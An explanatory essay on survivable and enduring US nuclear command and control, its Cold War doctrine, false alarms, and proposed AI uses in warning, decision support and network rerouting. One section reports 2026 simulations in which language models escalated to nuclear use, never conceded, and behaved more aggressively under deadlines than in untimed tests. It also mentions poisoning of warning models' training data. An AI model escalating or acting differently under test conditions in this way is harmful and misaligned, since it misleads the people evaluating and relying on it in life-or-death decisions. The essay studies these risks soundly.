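# Survivable and enduring nuclear command and control, and the use of AI in it

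## What the command system must do during and after a nuclear attack

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the collection of sensors, command posts, networks and procedures through which a country's leaders direct its nuclear forces. The American system has about 250 parts on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). These parts detect an attack, connect the president with advisers and commanders, and carry orders to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Many date from the Cold War, and the Pentagon is replacing much of the system. US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, plans to use AI to speed up human decision-making. Other nuclear-armed states have their own systems, but far less about them is public.

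Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Even a submarine that survives the attack undamaged adds nothing to deterrence if everyone with authority to order a launch is dead, or if the order cannot reach the crew. An attacker therefore has a reason to target leaders and communications first, which strategists call decapitation.

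American planners in the Cold War expected an attack on the command system. Bracken (2024) recalls that many war games and Air Force studies opened with a Soviet nuclear salvo against Washington. The Air Force also worried about the telephone network, the power grid and the command centers, and, besides direct nuclear strikes, about electronic warfare, anti-satellite weapons and electromagnetic pulse (EMP), the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can wreck electronics over a wide area. In Bracken's account, the attacker needed only to make the American response "ragged", so that it did less damage than an intact force would have.

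### Authority and the means of using it

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. NC3, which is often confused with it, consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people that carry that authority to the forces. Shanahan (2025) insists on this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. It matters in practice because a president can have undisputed legal authority but no working line to a single missile crew, and a fully working network can carry a command from someone who has no right to give it.

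US doctrine, as Shanahan summarizes it, requires command and control to be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring. The first three terms mean, roughly, that orders must get through, that they must arrive in time to be acted on, and that outsiders must not be able to block or forge them. A survivable system keeps working through an attack because its parts are hardened, mobile, hidden or duplicated. An enduring system keeps working for the length of the conflict.

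The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) divides the work into five functions:

- detecting an attack, giving warning of it and characterizing it (how large, from where, aimed at what);
- adapting nuclear plans to the situation;
- bringing decision-makers together in conference;
- receiving and executing the president's orders;
- managing and directing the forces.

The review requires the system to perform all five duties during and after an attack, whether nuclear or non-nuclear. Non-nuclear attacks include a cyberattack on a warning network or a conventional strike on a radar. Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, describes the last duty more specifically as "enduring control of surviving forces".

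The command system must meet two demands throughout, which engineers and officers call "always/never". Positive control means that the weapons can always be used when the president properly orders it, and negative control means that nobody can ever use them without that authorization. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) points out that these demands conflict. Another lock or code makes an unauthorized launch harder, but it also adds one more way for a genuine order to fail. Survivability worsens the conflict, because the obvious protection against decapitation is to give more command posts the ability to send a launch order, and negative control then has to hold at every one of them.

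### Why one launch order is not enough

A command system might consist of a bunker, a radio aircraft and a prearranged strike plan. If an attack destroys the bunker in the first minutes, the aircraft, already airborne, can still send the launch order, but a few hours later it runs out of fuel with no runway left to land on. This system is survivable in a minimal sense and delivers its retaliation, but it is not enduring. Once the aircraft is lost, nobody can find out which submarines and bombers remain or what the enemy has left. Nobody can redirect surviving crews or order them to hold fire, even if the enemy offers a ceasefire on the second day.

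An enduring system also needs sensors that still work after the first explosions, two-way communication links, planners who can write a new plan, and enough fuel and relief crews to operate for weeks. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, ties the ability to manage escalation or end a war to this kind of post-strike command.

The demand became US presidential policy around 1980. False alarms in November 1979 and June 1980 had deepened the Carter administration's worries about its command systems, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Jimmy Carter then signed two directives within a month, one on continuity of government and one on the use of nuclear weapons. The second, Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) of 25 July 1980, changed the purpose of the command system.

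Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, disliked a war plan built around massive strikes. He argued that if the country could fight only an all-out "spasm" nuclear war, an all-out war became more likely. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) describes the alternative his staff had in mind, "look-shoot-look", in which commanders would find a target with reconnaissance, strike it, assess the damage, and then decide again. Brzezinski's military aide William Odom expected days and weeks to pass while commanders searched for targets worth a scarce weapon. The plan also set aside reserve forces for later stages of the war. A command system that survived for only a few hours could not carry out such a plan. The White House's *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* (1980) called for improvements to forces, communications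 and intelligence to achieve "enduring survivability", one purpose of which was to let the country bargain for an acceptable end to the war.

In October 1981, Ronald Reagan replaced PD-59 with National Security Decision Directive 13, which set more demanding requirements. The text at the Reagan Library requires forces and command systems to be effective in "a nuclear war of indefinite duration". A further passage, in a copy at the National Security Archive, requires that commanders be able to control forces through a protracted conflict and still use a reserve after holding it back for an extended period. That same month, the Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (1981) said the new doctrine implied that an arsenal capable only of prompt, large-scale retaliation would no longer deter the Soviet Union.

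Critics thought this approach dangerous. Herbert Scoville, a former government official, feared that a search for less terrible ways to use nuclear weapons would weaken the inhibition against using them at all. After a public backlash, Reagan declared in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", though Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* records that Pentagon guidance signed the month before had embraced planning for a protracted one. It is also unclear how much hardware the directives produced. Odom later wrote that "little or nothing of consequence" came of the doctrinal change. He was an insider defending his own directive against its successor, so his judgment should be discounted somewhat, but it is a reason not to assume that the directives describe what was built. The requirement itself lasted. In 1987 the White House's *NSDD 281* again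 set the goal of an "enduring" command system, and the word is still in US doctrine.

### The path of one order

Hays follows the American system through a hypothetical large Russian first strike. Publicly stated warning times for an intercontinental attack run from 15 to 30 minutes, depending on the missiles' launch point and trajectory. Submarine-launched, regional and hypersonic weapons may leave only a few minutes. Any order meant to go out before the first impact must pass through everything described below in that time.

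The first sign of an attack would probably come from the Space-Based Infrared System, a small group of satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor soon after lift-off. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then pick up the missiles in mid-flight, providing evidence based on a different physical principle. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called the big warning satellites "juicy targets", and Russia and China are both developing weapons that could disrupt or destroy them. The radars stand at fixed, known sites and are vulnerable to blast and sabotage, and hackers could try to corrupt the data from either source. Satellites and radars are imperfect backups for each other, because without the satellites the earliest minutes of warning would be lost, and without the radars there would be no different kind of sensor to check the satellite data against.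 The radar network also has a gap to the south, because the United States retired its southern-facing radars in Texas and Georgia.

If the warning data look serious, officers convene a series of conferences over secure lines. The first assesses the warning. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Command to confirm the details and review the options. A final conference oversees the sending of the order. The hub for these conferences is the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, whose location is well known. A blast could destroy it, and a cyberattack could cut or garble its communications. Its backups include the Raven Rock bunker in Pennsylvania and Strategic Command's own center in Nebraska. Bunkers have become less safe as earth-penetrating weapons have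 improved, so the last resort is the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 shielded against EMP, from which the president or defense secretary can run a war. It needs runways and tanker aircraft to stay useful, which limits how long it can endure.

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase holding war plans and secure communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him, then picks from prepared strike options or from plans that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis. No one else has to approve the order. This makes the system vulnerable, because the president may be dead, in transit or out of contact. Brzezinski held surprise evacuation drills at the White House that exposed serious shortfalls. The president can give the order from Air Force One or the E-4B as well as from the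 bunker under the White House. If the ground command centers are destroyed, a general or admiral aboard another aircraft, on a mission known as Looking Glass, can direct nuclear operations under classified rules for passing on authority.

The National Military Command Center and Strategic Command turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and transmit it by several routes at once. These include ultra-high-frequency radio, the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites and very low frequency (VLF) radio. An enemy can jam a radio link, bomb a ground transmitter or attack a satellite. Besides producing EMP, nuclear explosions disturb the atmosphere enough to scatter or black out radio signals. The satellites are hardened and resist jamming. The E-6B Mercury, a modified Boeing 707, backs them up by trailing long wire antennas to send VLF signals, which penetrate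 seawater and reach submerged submarines. VLF carries very little data and only in one direction, so a captain can receive a launch order over it but cannot report back that he is alive. The link that best survives an attack is therefore of little use for establishing which forces survived.

At the far end, crews check the message against sealed codes issued to them in advance, and at least two people must act together. Most of the weapons also carry a permissive action link, an electronic lock that opens only with the right code. From there the three kinds of force behave quite differently:

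- Missiles in silos can go fastest, and nobody can call them back. If blast or EMP knocks out their underground control centers, a crew on the E-6B can launch them by radio.
- Bombers can take off early and turn around later, provided that a radio link to them still works. They need airfields, which are easy to hit.
- Submarines are the hardest to find and also the hardest to reach, so they depend most heavily on the VLF aircraft and the satellites.

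Part of the method for estimating how likely an order is to be received and carried out became public when the Nautilus Institute obtained a 2020 Strategic Command instruction. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) explains that the armed services must estimate the probability that crews receive a valid message and complete every required action in time. Strategic Command also grades the radio link between the launch-control aircraft and the silos, rating connectivity of 99% over a year as fully satisfactory and anything under 96% as unacceptable.

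Those standards are demanding, and the results are secret. A bigger problem is that Strategic Command's formula for the chance that a weapon arrives at its target leaves out the crew-and-message estimate and assumes that a valid order has come through. Hayes worries that this gives commanders, and above all presidents, false confidence. Hyten told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, but also that he could not really explain why the system worked so well. That peacetime record is impressive, but it is little evidence of how the system would perform in the hour after the first detonation. Cortino and Murphy note that experts frequently question whether links built to survive an attack would do so.

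### Why survivability buys time

A president warned of a nuclear attack could launch on warning, retaliating on sensor evidence before any weapon has landed. The alternative is to ride out the attack and decide whether to retaliate after weapons have landed. Waiting confirms whether the attack is real, since a false alarm produces no explosions, and shows what the enemy hit, but it also means losing whatever the attack destroys before the president decides.

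How much a president gives up by waiting to confirm an attack depends largely on the command system. Suppose he believes that nine in ten orders would still get through after a strike (the numbers are only for illustration). Waiting then sacrifices little and removes the risk of starting a nuclear war over a faulty reading. If he believes the figure is one in ten, waiting means giving up most of the deterrent, and the pressure to fire on an unconfirmed warning becomes very strong, even with identical sensors and incoming data. Endurance also matters. A president who expects to get only one message out has a reason to use it to commit all his forces, while one who expects to be in command next week can hold some back.

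The case for waiting is strongest where submarines carry much of the deterrent, because good communications cannot save a missile whose silo takes a direct hit. That case weakens if submarines become easy to find. Shanahan warns that AI-assisted tracking of submarines and mobile launchers could make a state less confident that it can retaliate, and so increase the incentive to strike first.

The opponent's confidence in its own command system also matters. PD-59 called for an American command system that could last, but it also put Soviet command centers high on the target list. Jeremy Stone, then director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to turn off the war if the United States destroyed them. He and others warned of growing pressure to fire on warning. They did not know that PD-59 contained a planned launch-on-warning option, because that part never leaked.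 Staff on Carter's National Security Council had objected to the option as "operationally a very dangerous thing".

US policy is deliberately ambiguous about when the country would launch its nuclear weapons. According to Hays, American operational plans include elements of launching on warning, launching after the first detonations and riding out the whole attack, and the government does not disclose which it would favor. The official reasoning is that an adversary cannot plan a surprise attack around the US response without knowing when it would come. Because launch on warning remains an option, a president could still have to decide within minutes of the first satellite report.

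## AI in warning and decision support, and the time leaders have to decide

AI might help officers with four tasks between the first satellite report and a president's decision. Officers classify signals, deciding, for example, whether a hot spot is a missile, a fire or a sensor fault. They combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture. They also try to predict what the adversary will do next, and they set out options for the president.

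Computers have done parts of nuclear warning and decision support for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union saw a role for automation in their nuclear systems as early as the 1960s, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). One aim was to get radar information to leaders sooner, giving them more time to decide whether to launch. Those systems follow rules that engineers write, so anyone who knows the rules can predict the output.

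A machine-learning program derives its rules from examples. It can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down, but engineers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. It also depends on good examples, and nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers have to train and test a warning model on missile tests, space launches and simulations.

### SIPRI's 2020 study

For their two-year study, Boulanin and colleagues held regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, and a cross-regional one in New York, with AI specialists and experts on arms control and nuclear strategy. They also surveyed public sources on the eight declared nuclear-armed states, leaving out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. For each country, they examined what its leaders wanted from military AI and how far its armed forces had adopted it.

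All eight governments had made AI a priority. The United States had published the most detailed military plans, and China and Russia seemed to use them as a benchmark. France and Britain had only begun to explain what they wanted, India and Pakistan had said even less, and little was known about North Korea. Hardly any had explained how they would use AI in their nuclear forces. The team warned that states might exaggerate or play down their progress, so the survey is a better guide to their ambitions than to their equipment.

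Boulanin and colleagues saw "major promise" for machine learning in early warning and in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. A drone might recognize individual objects and also suspicious situations, such as unusual troop movements. Software could search large and varied collections of intelligence, and might spot preparations for a nuclear attack sooner than analysts would.

They expected much less near-term change in command and control. Those systems were already highly automated, and ordinary rule-based software could automate them further if a government wanted that. Machine learning was also too unpredictable and opaque for work where an error could be catastrophic, and no one had a reliable way to verify its safety. The team foresaw smaller gains, such as better protection against jamming and cyberattacks. They also noted a new danger in warning systems, where an opponent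 could manipulate a model's performance by corrupting the data it learns from.

The study's description of the technology is out of date. It was written before language models came into wide use, and it covers narrow programs that did one task and failed outside it. The two U.S. projects most relevant to warning and decision support were still in development: Project Maven, which analyzed surveillance video, and Deep Green, which was meant to generate courses of action for commanders. A current language model can summarize intelligence, draft a plan and write arguments for it. The study's concern about unpredictability has held up better, as experiments from 2026 show.

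### American plans since then

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the longer passage that Hays quotes, Cotton said the command needed data scientists and advanced computing platforms at several levels of classification. He also promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use.

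The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice. But the promise does not specify how much work the human must do, so an officer who approves a computer's assessment after a ten-second glance is still in the loop.

Cotton's successor, Admiral Rich Correll, told a House hearing in March 2026 that AI was among the technologies changing the character of war, The Washington Times (2026) reported. He was speaking generally, and other evidence suggests that nuclear uses are not the first priority. The defense analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command offered opportunities as well as risks. Their June 2026 paper, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisited that argument and concluded that nuclear integration was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon (Scharre and Depp, 2026). Planning, intelligence analysis,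 operations and office work came first, although some nuclear work continued, for instance on the cybersecurity of NC3.

Work on missile tracking is moving faster. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is looking for AI that can reduce confusion in missile defense. Missile defense is a separate mission from nuclear warning, but the two share many satellites and radars. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says the planned tool would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi also reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other proposals involve comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or looking for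 odd readings that point to a broken sensor.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet strike under way. As senior officers convened a threat assessment conference, the missile force received a preliminary warning and all North American air defense interceptors went on alert. The officers then checked the raw satellite and radar data, found no sign of an attack, and canceled the alert. A software simulation of a Soviet attack had somehow got into the live warning display.

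On 3 June 1980 the American warning system again reported a Soviet attack, but the number of missiles on the screens kept changing. Missile and bomber crews went on alert while officers conferred. The raw data again showed no attack, and investigators later traced the fault to a single computer chip.

The Soviet false alarm was harder to assess. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the satellite warning system Oko reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was supervising the system, checked other intelligence with his team, but they could not establish whether the alarm was false. Petrov reported it as false anyway, because he knew the system's technical limits and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The alarm turned out to be a satellite system error.

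In the two American cases, the sensors were working and the fault lay somewhere between them and the display. Officers caught it because they could check the raw sensor data. An AI system that gave them only a finished assessment would remove that check. To preserve it, designers would have to keep the raw data available, and crews would have to practice reading it.

Petrov had no such check, because the satellite data were wrong. He relied on his knowledge of the equipment and his sense of what a real attack would look like. He was right, but the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack that opened with five missiles. Three correct judgments are also too few to show how reliable human review is. In both American incidents, forces had begun to go on alert before the review was over.

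### What a second sensor is worth

Dual phenomenology means checking a warning with two independent types of sensor that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Its value depends heavily on how independent the sensors are.

Suppose the chance of an attack in a given period is 1 in 100,000, and each sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods. Over 100 million periods, there would be 1,000 attacks. One sensor would detect 990 of them and give about 100,000 false alarms, so the chance of an attack after a single alarm is only about 1%.

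If a second sensor is added whose errors are independent of the first's, about 980 of the attacks set off both sensors, but both give a false alarm at the same time only about 100 times. When both give an alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore about 91%.

Suppose instead that a tenth of the false alarms have a shared cause, such as an error in one AI model that processes the data from both sensors. About 10,000 false alarms then appear on both channels, compared with the same 980 real detections, so two alarms mean only about a 9% chance of attack. Officers who believed the channels were independent would overestimate that chance about tenfold.

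| Illustrative case | Chance that an attack is under way |
|---|---|
| One alarm | about 1% |
| Two alarms, fully independent sensors | about 91% |
| Two alarms, a tenth of false alarms share a cause | about 9% |
| The same, but each sensor gives a tenth as many false alarms | about 49% |

The last row matters most for AI. Even if a fusion model cut each sensor's false alarms by 90%, an alarm from both sensors could still be less trustworthy than one from two cruder but independent sensors. One remedy is to process satellite and radar data with separately built models and show officers both results. Fusion could then help with the overall picture without replacing the independent check.

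The background chance of attack matters just as much. If a crisis raises it to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the original sensor means about a 50% chance of attack. Petrov made a judgment of this kind about the five missiles, using knowledge from outside the sensor data. Agahi writes that AI may be good at detecting a launch but still lack the political and military context needed to tell whether the launch is a threat.

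### Does faster processing give leaders more time?

Boulanin and colleagues thought that machine learning could give commanders a better picture of the situation and potentially more time to decide. The basic reasoning is sound. Suppose, again only for illustration, that missiles take 25 minutes to arrive, officers need 6 minutes to assess the warning, and sending and carrying out an order takes 5 minutes. That leaves 14 minutes for the conference and the decision. If software cuts the assessment to 2 minutes, leaders have 18 minutes.

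Software can save only a limited amount of time. A ground radar cannot confirm a launch until the missiles rise above its horizon, and it takes time to reach a president and explain the situation.

A more serious objection is that other people may use up the saved minutes. Commanders could ask for a decision earlier, so that more bombers and missiles get away before the first impact. Planners could add more options to the briefing, and an adversary could deploy faster weapons. In a partial precedent from the Cold War, both superpowers automated warning to gain time, yet in 1983 Petrov still had only minutes to make his judgment. By then missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat, so automation may have saved some time, but not enough to offset the missiles' greater speed.

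Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could also make the extra minutes worthless. Four more minutes help only if someone uses them to question the assessment. Petrov doubted Oko partly because he knew its faults. Better software may make such doubt less likely, because an officer whose system has been right for ten years has little practice in overruling it.

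There is little public evidence about how warning crews behave with such software, so any estimate of the size of this effect is largely a guess. Agahi cites an example from conventional war, the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. How far AI contributed to that strike remains unclear, so it is weak evidence for automation bias specifically.

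Hays wants AI in the system and counts faster decision support among its benefits, but he does not measure success by speed. He argues that modernization must use AI in ways that strengthen resilience, keep meaningful human control and preserve strategic stability. A quick assessment is of little use if the link that carries it to the president has failed, and Hays sees problems across the whole system. Its satellites are under threat, the move from analog to digital equipment opens it to new cyber and electronic attacks, and responsibility for fixing these problems is divided among too many organizations.

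Hays's priority also looks right on the question of time. In the example above, AI gives leaders four more minutes, and only if procedures protect that time. A survivable command system gives them more by letting a president wait until the first weapons land, and commanders have less reason to shorten that wait. Faster processing is still worth having, as long as the rules reserve the saved time for checking and do not move the decision earlier.

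### Language models in simulated crises

Two experiments from 2026 are relevant to the last of the four tasks, setting out options. In one, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

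Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 from a lower level to all-out war twice.

GPT-5.2 escalated far more often under time pressure. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won six of its eight matches against them. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look much more restrained than it was.

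The game's design explains some of this, because its rules rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that took the more aggressive action. Payne's count of tactical use includes every action at or above that level, some of which are only threats. The scenarios also varied with the deadlines, so he could not fully separate their effects. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and the developers have since released newer models than the ones he tested.

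In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI ran a much larger and simpler test. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

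The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The rate of nuclear answers was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, though Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear answers significantly for three models, by at most 8 percentage points.

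This test has the opposite weakness to Payne's. Each question stood alone and had fixed answers, and a model could not ask for more information or consult an ally. Neither experiment tested human experts on the same choices, but Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

Nuclear use was common in a long contest that rewarded escalation and rare in answers to single questions, so neither rate predicts what a model would recommend in a real command post. The inconsistency between runs is a more direct problem for decision support. A staff officer who asks a question once and passes on the answer may not know that a second run would have given the president different advice, and in a real alert there may be no time for a second run.

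## AI in communications networks, and the risk of shared failure

Once a president has chosen an option, the order has to reach the crews, and their reports have to come back for as long as the war lasts. The argument for using AI in the networks that carry these messages is mainly speed and scale. A network under attack could lose many links within minutes, in combinations that nobody has rehearsed. Hays expects that AI tools could detect such disruptions, reroute traffic and restore service faster than human operators.

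A network of this kind would work roughly as follows:

1. Terminals and relays constantly measure signal strength, error rates and delays, and software compares the readings with the normal pattern.
2. When the readings change, the software estimates the cause. Jamming raises the background noise while the equipment keeps working. A destroyed relay goes silent. An intruder may leave the signal untouched and show up only as odd traffic.
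3. The software ranks the remaining routes by how likely each is to deliver the message in time, how much data it can carry, and whether an enemy may have tampered with it.
4. It sends the message and, where the link runs both ways, waits for an authenticated reply.
5. It tries to repair the lost link, for instance by changing frequency or restarting a terminal, and returns traffic to it once it passes a test.

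Much of this needs no machine learning. Internet routers have sent traffic around broken links for decades by following fixed rules. Machine learning would help most with diagnosing the problem, because nobody can write a rule for every mixture of jamming, damage and intrusion.

AI rerouting would probably do little to help deliver a launch order, because the United States already sends an emergency action message by several routes at once. It would do more for endurance, because route selection matters more for traffic that is bulky, runs both ways or goes on for weeks, such as a conference between the president and commanders, or reports on which bombers survived.

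### Proposals, research and equipment in service

Automation in nuclear communications dates back to at least 1968, when the US Strategic Air Command brought into service a system that, once a person had activated it, could transmit emergency action messages even if an attack then destroyed the command centers. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) describe this precedent and suggest two further uses of automation. One is a "self-healing" network that reorganizes itself after jamming or a physical attack. The other is a fleet of uncrewed, long-endurance aircraft that could serve as "pseudo-satellites", relaying messages if an enemy disrupted the real satellites.

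They call many of these ideas speculative. Their paper mostly concerns rule-based automation, and they considered machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. The aircraft are attractive because an anti-satellite weapon cannot shoot them down, but they would still need airfields and maintenance, and a fault in a shared autopilot could ground the whole fleet.

Air Force officers want something similar. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes Major General Ty Neuman, a planner at the command that runs the bombers and land-based missiles. He said AI should find the fastest and most secure route from the president to the forces, because a human operator could not tell which of many signals an enemy had compromised. He also said a human must stay in the loop, because corrupted data could make the AI's output wrong.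 These statements are hard to reconcile, because an operator who cannot judge the routes will not recognize when the AI has chosen a bad one. The operator needs separate evidence, such as an authenticated reply from the receiving crew.

Hays reports that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, is developing software agents that defend networks on their own. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System uses cloud computing and mesh networks, in which nodes relay traffic for one another, but the Air Force has not formally brought it into nuclear operations.

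Much less is in service. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes an unclassified workshop of 30 officials, academics and other specialists. Participants said existing AI was mainly used in early warning and signals processing, and the warning software they described follows written rules. They noted that much of the US system was too old to support newer AI in operations. For communications, they discussed what AI could do, such as verifying identities and signals. The kind of rerouting Neuman described is best treated as an intention.

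Even less is known about other countries. Pakistan reportedly has a fully automated strategic command and control support system, but public descriptions do not make clear what it automates. It could do anything from displaying missile positions to routing orders, and it may not use machine learning.

### The American replacement program

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernizing NC3, which has roughly 250 parts, would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of the visible work concerns aircraft, satellites and cables.

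The E-6B relays orders to submarines and controls missile launches from the air. The Navy's E-130J Phoenix II, a modified C-130J transport, will take over only the relay job. Newdick (2026) reports in *First C-130J For Navy's New E-130J Phoenix II Ballistic Submarine Communications Fleet* that the first C-130J for the new fleet had arrived by mid-October 2026. The Navy plans to field 31 E-130Js, about twice its current number of E-6Bs, according to Aviation Week's *New Report Details E-130J Tacamo Fleet Size, Costs*. The Air Force has a separate and much younger program for launch control, Looking Glass-Next, and announced a first meeting with industry in December 2025. Upgrades should keep the E-6B flying until fiscal 2038.

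The contractor Sierra Nevada is building the E-4C, which will replace the E-4B flying command post, by adding antennas, computers and radiation protection to 747s (Losey, 2024, *Sierra Nevada gears up to build US Air Force ‘doomsday’ planes*). The Air Force is also still spending on the E-4B, under a contract worth up to $984 million that runs to June 2037 (Bennet, 2026, *Joint Venture to Continue Modernization of USAF E-4B*).

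Evolved Strategic SATCOM should replace the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites by the 2030s, and Hays says its modular design leaves room to add AI later. Army Recognition's *U.S. Plans $2 Billion Underground Network for New LGM-35A Sentinel ICBM* (2026) describes hardened underground links for the Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman III. Because these links are buried, they can resist jamming without AI.

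These programs should make the hardware more varied. For instance, once the E-6B's two jobs move to separate fleets, a fault in one type of aircraft can no longer stop both, unless the Air Force also chooses the C-130J.

Other plans would tie the nuclear system more closely to outside networks. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services and with allies, using AI to sort and analyze the data. It is mainly for conventional forces, but the fourth of the five lines of effort in its strategy is to integrate NC3 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

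The Pentagon has also looked to commercial systems for future NC3 improvements. An attacker would have to destroy many more satellites to disable a large commercial constellation. But Hays warns that distributed networks are going into service faster than officials can work out how to certify them, which means formally showing that they will perform exactly as intended in a nuclear crisis. The AEHF satellites are certified, but many newer networks that might contribute to NC3 are not.

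### How dispersed equipment comes to share a fault

Spreading command posts and relays across a continent protects them against a bomb that can hit only one of them, but not against a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts at once.

Horowitz and colleagues recount that in 2007 a software fault caused eight F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel subsystems and some of their communications as they crossed the international date line. Having eight aircraft gave no redundancy against the fault, because all of them had it. Careful testing can reduce such errors, but Horowitz and colleagues think error-free software is unrealistic outside very narrow applications.

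A communications network can become centralized in the same way while its antennas stay far apart:

- **Data.** Every router may depend on one shared map of which stations are still working. If the map is wrong, they all make the same mistake.
- **Cloud computing.** Several command posts may run on the same data centers, or need the same login service.
- **Software.** One faulty update can reach every terminal overnight.
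- **Suppliers.** Products from two companies may contain the same chip or the same borrowed code.

Harper (2026), in *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands*, reports that the Pentagon's combatant commands, including Strategic Command, are due to move their common-use IT to a single network, DoDNet, by the end of fiscal 2028. Common-use IT is far removed from the systems that carry launch orders. One modern network may well be easier to monitor and patch than many old ones, but a bad update or a stolen administrator's password can do more damage on it.

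### Five links and one program

A hypothetical example shows how much a shared fault can matter. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of disabling each of five independent links. All five would then fail together in 0.24% of attacks (0.3⁵), or about one in 400.

If all five links depend on one routing program that fails 5% of the time and takes every link down with it, the chance of total failure rises to 5.2%. The program may also improve the links by finding ways around jamming. If it cuts each link's failure rate from 30% to 20%, the chance that all five fail independently drops to 0.03%, but the chance of total failure is still 5.0%, nearly all of it from the program's own fault. With that improvement, the program reduces the overall risk only if it fails less than about 0.2% of the time.

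A failure rate below 0.2% would be very hard to demonstrate. To show it with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 1,500 realistic trials without a failure, and nobody can run a realistic trial of a nuclear attack.

The example understates the case for AI because it treats the links as independent, while in reality one nuclear explosion can disturb several radio paths at once. If such shared causes already cut all five links 2% of the time, and the software halves this by finding a path around the disturbance, the software is worth having as long as the chance of its own shared fault stays below about 1.2%. The case for AI rerouting is therefore strongest when it reduces the shared failures already in the network.

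Engineers have three main remedies. They can use separately built programs to manage different links, isolate some links from the software altogether, or make sure that crews can switch the program off and run the links by hand. The same invented numbers give a rough idea of how much each remedy would help.

| Illustrative case | Chance that all five links fail |
|---|---|
| No shared software, each link fails 30% of the time | 0.24% |
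| Shared software that fails 5% of the time | 5.2% |
| The same, with each link's failure rate cut to 20% | 5.0% |
| Two separate programs, one for three links and one for two | 0.5% |
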